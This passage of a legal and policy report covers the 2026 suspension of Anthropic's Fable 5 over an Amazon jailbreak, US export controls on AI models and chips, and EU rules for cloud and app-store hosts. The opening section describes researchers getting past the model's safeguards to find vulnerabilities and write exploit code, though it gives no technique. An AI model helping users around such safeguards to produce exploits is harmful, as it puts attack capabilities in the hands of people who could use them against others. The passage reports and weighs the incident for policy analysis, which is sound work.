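Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the administration feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos, and White House officials were reportedly worried about China in particular. Lutnick's letter did not explain the specific concern. Anthropic says officials had given it only verbal evidence when it shut the models down.

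Anthropic's main reply was that other models could do the same things. On 12 June, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as minor, relatively simple and previously known, and said publicly available models could find them without a bypass. After two weeks of testing, the company reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

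If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did nothing to stop anyone from carrying out the attacks in Amazon's report, since a Chinese hacker could have used Kimi. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for Lutnick, who runs the department, but this is Anthropic's wording of CAISI's view.

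The government could reasonably have worried about more than these vulnerabilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. A narrow bypass found within two days might have been the first of several. Anthropic replies that the safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within that margin. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic admits that someone will probably find one eventually.

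The evidence favours Anthropic on the jailbreak. The directive looks easier to defend as a precaution taken before officials had time to run tests, but that defence weakens with each day after CAISI could have run them, and officials kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. It is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score very low on the first measure. A shared scale would be useful to a future commerce secretary with 90 minutes to decide, although the companies whose models it rates are drafting it.

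### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows a licence requirement where an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities give that finding of risk some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

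It is also uncertain whether the models legally count as "technology". The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or source code, as controlled technology.

The harder question is whether access to a hosted model counts as an export. Fable 5 users send text to a data centre and get text back, but never receive the model's parameters. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

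Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely response that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because users can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because export rules don't treat ordinary software that way. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code is a deemed export, but giving them the finished program is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. BIS has also said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

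The government has a better case over Anthropic's own engineers, because foreign staff who work directly with the parameters probably receive the technology. It could also argue that Congress has in effect accepted BIS's power to define deemed exports. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for developing a restricted item. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Free speech law may also be an obstacle.

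Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with questions about this new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so a court may never decide whether it was legal. Without a ruling, the method would remain available for the next model. It works quickly even if it is unlawful, because a company facing criminal penalties will usually comply first and argue later. Anthropic did that in June, whereas it took the Pentagon to court.

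### Amazon as host, investor, competitor and informant

Amazon hosts and invests in Anthropic, and it sells its own AI models that compete with Claude. In June it passed on the warning that led the government to take Anthropic's best model off the market.

Amazon appears to have had little financial motive for doing this deliberately. It lost sales of Fable 5 for 18 days and endangered Anthropic, in which it had a very large stake, shortly before the company went public. Any gain for Amazon's own models must have been small, since customers could switch to other versions of Claude. Amazon's security staff had good reasons to test a model that ran in its data centres, and they told Anthropic what they had found. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. An Amazon spokesperson said governments often ask the company about security risks and that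 it does not share details of these discussions.

The arrangement would still worry a competitor with fewer powerful backers. A large cloud company can test any model it hosts and take the results directly to a Cabinet secretary. It doesn't have to publish them or disclose its interests, and the developer has no right to reply before officials act. Amazon's stake in Anthropic probably discouraged it from exaggerating the danger, but it might be less careful about a developer in which it had no investment.

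In June, Amazon had more influence as an informant than as a host. It could have removed Fable 5 from Bedrock under its own rules, but customers would have moved to Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Jassy's call to Bessent led to all four routes to the model being closed about a day later. In Kraakman's terms, Amazon acted as a whistle-blower rather than a gatekeeper, because it withheld the service only after the government had acted and Anthropic had asked it to.

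Officials also chose what to do with the information. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models, but the administration imposed export controls only on Anthropic, which it had been fighting since February.

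## What does US law require of compute providers?

Providers that rent out AI chips inside the United States still have few legal duties to check their customers. Providers that rent out American chips abroad have had many more since 19 November 2026, but mainly for customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote to Anthropic, and the clouds that hosted the model had no general duty to know who was using it.

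### Customer checks that Commerce proposed and did not finish

On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to identify their customers, as American banks have had to do for decades. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks, then disappearing before investigators could trace them.

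In January 2024, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required providers to find out whether each customer was foreign and, if so, to verify its identity and record its address, source of payment, contact details and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to identify the people who owned or controlled a corporate customer, make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and certify their procedures to Commerce every year. Commerce could have banned or limited accounts held by particular foreigners, or accounts from whole countries with a record of abuse.

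President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a second duty to the draft. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer that was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included the expected amount of compute and the dates of the run. Until Commerce chose its own definition, the order covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train on a single cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

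The provider would not have had to stop the training. The reporting duty also did not cover inference, so a foreigner who rented chips to run a finished model would have had to prove who they were, but nobody would have had to tell the government what the model could do.

Trade groups objected that honest foreign customers would move to foreign clouds and criminals would use stolen identities. They were probably right about criminals, given the stolen Azure accounts in Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit. The objection is weaker for AI training, because a company that needs thousands of chips for months can't easily pay for them with a stolen card.

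When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the legal basis for the training reports and for a separate requirement that owners of very large computing clusters tell the government the clusters' location and computing power. The 2021 order still stands, so Commerce could finish the rule on identity checks, but there is no sign of a final version. Providers must still refuse to serve people on US sanctions lists.

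### How Chinese companies came to rent chips abroad

BIS, Commerce's export control agency, has more power over chips than over cloud accounts, because it can require a licence to export chips. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it extended the restriction to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data centre in a third country that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

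BIS had encouraged the view that renting was allowed. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside export rules because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

BIS first required checks on remote users as a condition of selling chips directly to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, created a way to sell some less powerful chips there. Under the rule, the buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the licence applicant must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

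### What has needed a licence since November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre that the sender knows will give a restricted company a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips in question. TPP is the US measure of a chip's power.

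A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Dublin is restricted, and so is an Irish group's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai.

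The seller must apply for the licence if it knows about the restricted customer before it ships the chips. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator must apply, even if the chips don't move, because BIS counts the change of use as a transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this duty applies even to a holder who had no part in the original export. The rule also covers chips built into a foreign-made server.

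American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt from the licence requirement, according to WilmerHale. Microsoft would need a licence to rent more than a certain number of chips in the Netherlands to a restricted company, just as a Dutch firm would.

Data centres inside the United States appear to be outside the rule, because a licence is needed only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and renting out chips in Virginia is none of these. BIS nonetheless describes the control as covering data centres "wherever located". The 2024 proposal was aimed at American providers that rent out chips in this way. Without it, a Beijing company can apparently rent 5,000 chips in Virginia, subject to sanctions and other controls, while a Norwegian data centre would need a licence to offer the company the same service.

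The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of these chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the eventual user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS every month.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. For Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of roughly 36,000, the limit is about 330 chips.

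The table shows what would happen if a foreign data centre ran various systems for a restricted company. The DeepSeek figures come from the company's own accounts of its training run and one day's service in February 2025. DeepSeek used the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market with the same TPP as the H100 but slower connections between chips.

| System | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed? |
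|---|---|---|---|
| The tenants' chatbot on one server | 8 | 0.13 million | No |
| A company assistant on 90 servers | 720 | 11.4 million | No |
| The same assistant on 100 servers | 800 | 12.6 million | Yes |
| DeepSeek's public chatbot service, daily average | About 1,814 | 28.7 million | Yes |
| Training run for DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 32.4 million | Yes |

The limit is low compared with the compute used for frontier training. Even at full theoretical speed, 760 H100s would need about five months to perform the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and in practice they would need closer to a year. But a popular chatbot exceeds the limit through inference alone. BIS intended the rule to cover deployment as well as development, since its stated aim is to control the compute used to train or run advanced models.

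Aggregate TPP depends on how many chips a company rents, not how long it uses them. A restricted company that rents 800 H100s for a day uses 19,200 chip-hours and is over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year uses more than 6 million and is under it. A company could also stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of three unconnected data centres, because BIS adds data centres together only if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work as one system. The rule makes it harder to run a large model in one place but still allows a company to run many smaller ones.

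BIS has not clearly said whether to combine the chips rented by several restricted companies that share a data centre, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, if two unrelated Chinese firms rent 400 chips each, both are within the limit, but their total exceeds it.

The only notable exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content on sites such as online shops and social networks. A system that generates any new text, images or software does not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement. Katten found a contradiction, because another passage in BIS's explanation gives operators that already serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

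### Asking about customers' customers

Chip sellers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects a seller to learn how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The seller must keep records of what it finds, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

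A server maker also has to ask about the clients of a data centre's customers. Suppose it sells to a data centre in Norway. The data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Canadian software company, which uses them to train a model for a retailer in Shanghai. Although the data centre's customer is Canadian, the compute benefits a Chinese company, so the sale needs a licence if the server maker knows about the retailer. The server maker therefore has to ask the data centre, and the data centre has to ask the Canadian company whom it works for.

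A seller that needs no licence must still tell the recipient in writing that a later change of use could require one. Katten advises data centres to go further and ban restricted use and resale in their contracts, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Customers will then see a government rule as a term in their cloud contract, and the provider will probably be the first to contact those who break it. Providers that do this act as regulatory intermediaries.

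Earlier in November, Nvidia had set its own limit, telling data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. An older BIS control has a similar test and applies if a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute. But a data centre with 20,000 H100s could rent 40 per cent of them to Chinese firms, meet Nvidia's requirement, and still be about ten times over the new limit.

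### The February deadline and the question of authority

Data centres that already supply a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they must have the licence by then, not just apply for it. An operator that misses the date may "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new American chips. BIS has not defined "significant volume" for this purpose, though it presumably means the 12 million limit.

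BIS also claims that some of this business was already illegal. It says the 2023 rule required a licence to export chips to a data centre whose main remote user is a Chinese company, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments significant but contestable. The objection seems fair, because BIS had earlier advised companies that renting out compute was not an export.

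The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce explicit power to control access to American technology over a network. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. According to WilmerHale, BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

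The rule avoids part of this problem by regulating what happens to the chips rather than the rental service. That works reasonably well for new shipments, since export law has long let BIS ask how a buyer will use controlled goods. It is harder to justify when an operator has had its chips in place for two years and only its customers have changed. Courts may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 export control law excludes most of the usual ways of challenging a federal agency.

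The administration may have been divided as well. BIS (2026) described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule formally repeals most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

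The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 19 countries in the top tier, including the United States, Japan and Britain, and puts Macau and the embargoed countries in the bottom tier. Most countries were in the middle tier, where each had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Small buyers could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without counting against the quota, more than twice the amount that now triggers a licence for restricted companies.

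Large cloud companies could have avoided the quotas by becoming approved data-centre operators. They would have had to meet security standards and accept limits on where they built, including keeping at least 75 per cent of their AI compute in top-tier countries. This was the closest the United States has come to licensing large cloud companies as such. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule abolished the approval scheme without replacing it.

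The repeal also removed the export category for model weights (a model's trained parameters). The category had covered the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and could have required a developer or its cloud host to get a licence before storing the weights in many countries. Commerce can still restrict particular models by letter, as it did with Fable 5, but no standing rule now specifies which models American providers need permission to host abroad.

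### Renting chips and buying answers

If the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group rents 800 H100s in Norway to run an open-weight AI model, the data centre needs a US licence. If the subsidiary instead pays an American developer for access to a hosted model, possibly nobody needs a licence, even if the hosted model is better.

BIS has narrowed this gap. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads BIS's explanation of the rule as covering a data centre even if its unrestricted customer only provides models to a restricted company. An American developer that runs its model in Norway and sells answers to the subsidiary seems to be such a customer.

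But the developer could answer the subsidiary's questions from Virginia, where the rule appears not to apply. Even with chips in Norway, it is hard to say how much compute the subsidiary receives, because thousands of customers share the same chips. If BIS counts every chip that runs the model, one Chinese customer could put the whole service over the limit of 760 H100s. If it counts only the subsidiary's share, hardly any customer would reach that limit. BIS's older advice that using cloud software remotely is not an export also favours the developer.

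Reuters reported in August 2024, from public tender documents, that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or AI services through the cloud. One was Sichuan University, which was buying 40 million tokens (the units of text that models process) from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service through a Chinese supplier, a purchase that would have cost a few thousand dollars at most. When Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, it said that such companies had kept using its services through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

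The Remote Access Security Act might not close the gap either. It would let Commerce control remote access to items covered by export rules, but Commerce would still have to write the controls, and BIS has just removed its only general category for AI models. For now, the Singapore subsidiary mostly needs a developer's contractual permission. Anthropic would refuse because of who owns the subsidiary, but a developer with looser terms could accept it.

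### What the states require

California came close to regulating compute providers directly in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on whether one counts 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

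When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- keep the IP addresses used for access and the times of access
- keep records for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run its models

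The last duty was unusual because it concerned what an operator could do to a running system. The operator would have needed a working off switch for any customer at that scale. The bill did not require the operator to use it whenever a model turned out to be dangerous, though it allowed the attorney general to sue and seek a court order.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Because he objected to how the bill chose models, it is hard to tell whether he would also have vetoed a narrower bill about clusters.

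A year later Newsom signed SB 53, California's current law on large AI developers, which left out the duties on cluster operators. Its main infrastructure provision directs officials to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which would add a provider without regulating existing ones.

The New York and Illinois laws also apply to developers. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced that ban with duties closer to California's. None of the three laws makes a company responsible for a frontier model merely for hosting it. Amazon may have duties under these laws for models it trains itself, but not for hosting Claude on Bedrock.

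Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, by contrast, requires any government restriction on the lawful private use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. If Montana adopted duties for computing cluster operators like those in California's SB 1047, they would have to meet that test.

### Does any duty depend on how dangerous the system is?

BIS justifies the November rule by citing real dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But whether a data centre needs a licence depends on where its customer is headquartered and how many chips the customer can use. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes remote access as a route for diversion, much like a shipment of servers to China. A safety test would instead assess what the model can do and how well its developer has protected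 it.

The rule distinguishes between kinds of AI system only in its exemption for recommender systems, and the distinction is crude. It exempts a Chinese retailer's tool for suggesting shoes but not the same retailer's tool for writing shoe descriptions. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so an official could ask for a model's safety tests, but the rule does not make approval depend on them.

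Some other federal duties depend on use or content. BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans may need a licence to support the training of a model if they know it is meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China and certain other countries. This could apply to a cloud company that knows of such a purpose. Cloud providers must also report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, though they have no duty to search for it. Neither duty requires a provider to assess a model before hosting it.

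Under US law, a data centre in Norway would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company for a chatbot that helps children with arithmetic. It probably wouldn't need one to rent 80,000 to a Canadian company for a model that can break into banks, unless another control applied or it knew that the Canadian company served a restricted company. US law would let the data centre decide whether to refuse the Canadian company under its own terms.

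## How far do European, British and Chinese rules reach clouds and model hosts?

Authorities in the EU, Britain and China can all force companies that host or distribute an AI system to stop providing it. China routinely does this through its app stores. In the main European case so far, a regulator sent the app stores a notice and let them decide whether to act. In all three places, it is much harder to force a company to keep carrying a system it wants to drop.

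### When a marketplace counts as a distributor

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on a system's provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Distributors have lighter duties. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes the system available on the EU market. That definition doesn't mention app stores, model hubs or cloud marketplaces, so their status depends on what each one does.

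Suppose a Danish retailer uses a cloud company's online marketplace to buy software that ranks job applicants. The cloud company lists the product, bills the retailer and keeps a commission, much like a shop, which is the standard example of a distributor. If it only rented servers to the software's maker, it probably wouldn't be a distributor. A marketplace could also argue that it merely stores other companies' listings. The AI Act leaves the EU's separate liability rules for such intermediaries unchanged, and no court appears to have decided how the two sets of rules apply together.

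A distributor's duties apply only to high-risk systems and, like the other high-risk rules, start in December 2027 at the earliest. According to *Article 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the law, a distributor must check that the system has a CE mark and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions. It must also check that the provider has put its name on the system and has a quality management system.

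These are checks on paperwork, so the marketplace would not have to test whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men. But if information it holds gives it reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, the marketplace must stop offering the system until somebody fixes the problem. If it has already sold the system, it must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure another responsible company does. A large distributor that ignores these duties faces the same maximum fine as a model developer that ignores the Commission.

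Article 24 therefore requires a private company to refuse some AI systems, on its own judgement and at its own risk. It gives the company little reason to look for faults, because the duty depends on what the company already knows. It also won't affect most chatbots, including the tenants' helpline, because they are not high-risk.

Model hubs are harder to classify because they mostly hold models, which the Act treats as components of AI systems. Hugging Face also adds a widget to many model pages that lets visitors run the model in their browser. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), a study of how image generators label their output, notes that Hugging Face supplies the infrastructure and turns the widgets on by default, while the model's owner can change the settings. It concludes that it is not easy to decide which of them must comply with the Act.

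The Act's newest ban seems to leave hosts out. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and it took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Under the ban, according to the preamble to the amending law, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not market a system that is intended to make such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer may not use any system to make it. Unless it offers the app as its own, a cloud company that merely stores someone else's "nudify" app is neither a provider nor a deployer, so authorities would have to use other laws against it.

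### Orders to restrict a website or app

The AI Act extends Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing products, to AI systems. If a product poses a serious risk that no other effective means would remove, Article 14 lets member states' authorities require either a warning to users or the removal of content about the product from an "online interface". If nobody complies, they can order information society service providers to restrict access to the interface.

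The EU terms "online interface" and "information society service" are both broad. The first includes any website or application through which a company gives end users access to its products (EUR-Lex, 2024). The second means almost any service that a company sells online, so it covers cloud hosts and internet providers.

Suppose a Brazilian company offers Europeans a chatbot that assesses heart symptoms, and it keeps telling people with chest pain to rest. The company ignores a French order to remove it. The authorities could then order the cloud company that hosts the website, or French internet providers, to block the site, even though neither has broken any rule. In some member states they may need a court's approval first.

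No authority is publicly known to have used this power against an AI system. But in November 2021, France used a similar power in consumer law to make search engines and app stores delist Wish, an online marketplace that sold dangerous toys and electrical goods. Wish's website stayed open, but its app was still missing from French app stores more than a year later. Such an order would probably soon hurt an AI developer that depends on new downloads.

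The 2026 amending law may also have given the European Commission the power to restrict online interfaces. It makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT. According to the preamble, the AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority and can use general powers that the new law doesn't specifically limit. These seem to include restricting online interfaces, though nobody has tested this reading.

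### Notices and orders under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, applies to every company that stores information for its customers, including app stores, model hubs and ordinary cloud hosts. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal content its customers store if it doesn't know about the content, or removes it quickly after finding out. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, so a cloud company doesn't have to search its servers for illegal AI systems.

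Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept notices of illegal content from anyone and to decide on them in a timely, diligent and objective way. After a sufficiently clear notice, a host can't claim ignorance, at least if it could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Illegal content includes information connected with an illegal product or service, so a notice could concern an app that breaks the AI Act. The new ban on nudify systems is most likely to affect a hub through such notices.

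Courts and authorities can also order a host to remove something. Article 9 sets out what such an order must contain and requires the host to report what it has done. The power to issue the order, however, must come from another EU or national law.

It is less clear how these rules apply to a file of model parameters. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a legal article on model hubs, argues that if a model has memorised illegal material and easily reproduces it, storing the model is functionally the same as storing the material. The host could then be liable if it leaves the model up after receiving a notice. This is much less certain if the model only combines what it has learned into something new, such as a picture in a living artist's style. The hub often can't see the training data, so it may not learn of a problem until many people are using the model.

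Managed model platforms may have less protection than hubs. The liability exemption covers information that a customer provides, whereas a platform like Bedrock chooses the models in its catalogue and runs them to produce new text. European courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as information provided by the customer.

The DSA requires a host to explain most removals to the affected customer, and larger online platforms must also offer a complaints process and take part in outside dispute settlement. A developer can use these procedures to challenge a mistaken removal, but the DSA doesn't give developers a right to be hosted. A hub can still ban a lawful type of model under its published terms, provided it applies them fairly.

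### DeepSeek and Grok in the app stores

Data protection regulators were the first in Europe to act against a widely used chatbot through app stores. The Chinese developer DeepSeek ran its app from servers in China and had no office in the EU. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. By the next day the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

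Italy's Garante addressed its order to DeepSeek, after the app had already left the stores. People who had installed the app could still use it at first. The case is weak evidence that regulators can make app stores remove an app, but it shows that losing a store listing doesn't immediately end a service.

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or to withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, and told them to review her notice promptly and decide whether to block the app.

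Apple and Google do not appear to have removed the app. They had a plausible legal excuse, because a store can hardly judge whether a company in Hangzhou protects data as well as EU law requires without a detailed legal examination. Kamp could have fined DeepSeek, but she would have struggled to collect the money in China. Although she had found the app unlawful, two American companies decided whether Germans could download it.

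The notice also concerned only the app's data transfers, so it did not affect copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models on European servers.

The dispute over Grok in January 2026 put the app stores under public pressure without any legal notice. Users of X had been using Grok to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. On 9 January three US senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores, citing the stores' own terms. Campaign groups made similar demands, but Apple and Google left both apps up.

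Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X itself on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. X had already limited the feature to paying users, and it then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The pressure on the stores may have contributed to these changes, but so may the threat of fines and the temporary blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia.

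The Commission can put legal pressure on Apple's and Google's app stores because both are "very large online platforms" under the DSA and must assess and reduce serious risks that their services create. In October 2025 it asked the two companies how they kept harmful apps, including nudify tools, away from children. If it found their precautions inadequate, it could fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each store is therefore responsible for its general policy on such apps, but chooses which ones to remove.

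### Competition law and the cloud

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses "gatekeeper" more narrowly than Kraakman does, to mean a very large platform that businesses depend on to reach customers. On 25 June 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission cited lock-in, high switching costs, and the AI tools and partnerships that have become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud.

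AWS has about 30 per cent of the European cloud market and Azure 25 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way...*. The European Commission was set to designate both as gatekeepers within weeks and add new conditions, according to a Reuters report that CNA carried on 30 November as *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Reuters' sources would not describe the conditions. Amazon says the European market is already competitive, and Microsoft complains that the Commission has overlooked Google Cloud's growth.

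The two companies would have six months to comply after designation. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* lists the main duties as fair treatment of business users, data portability and interoperability, and puts the maximum fine at 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. An existing rule bars gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with them. This would help AI developers who sell through a rival's cloud, and would address part of Anthropic's worry that cloud providers can see its prices and terms.

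None of this would stop Amazon from dropping Claude. The DMA's rule on fair conditions of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. An AI developer can already invoke it if Apple's or Google's app store treats its app unfairly, although the store can still refuse an app that breaks reasonable general conditions. The undisclosed new conditions could change the rules for clouds.

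Ordinary competition law has already forced one large company to carry rival AI systems. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would bar general-purpose chatbots from the business version of WhatsApp, while its own assistant, Meta AI, would stay. In December Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during its investigation, and Meta let rival chatbots keep serving Italian phone numbers.

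An AI developer would find it harder to get the same result from a cloud company. The authority must first show that the company probably dominates its market, which is difficult when AWS has 30 per cent of it and two strong competitors. In the *Android Auto* case of 2025, the EU's highest court held that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if its rivals could survive without it. But the court also accepted that a threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal, and a cloud company that dropped a model as dangerous would rely on that.

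### Rights to leave, and rules for banks

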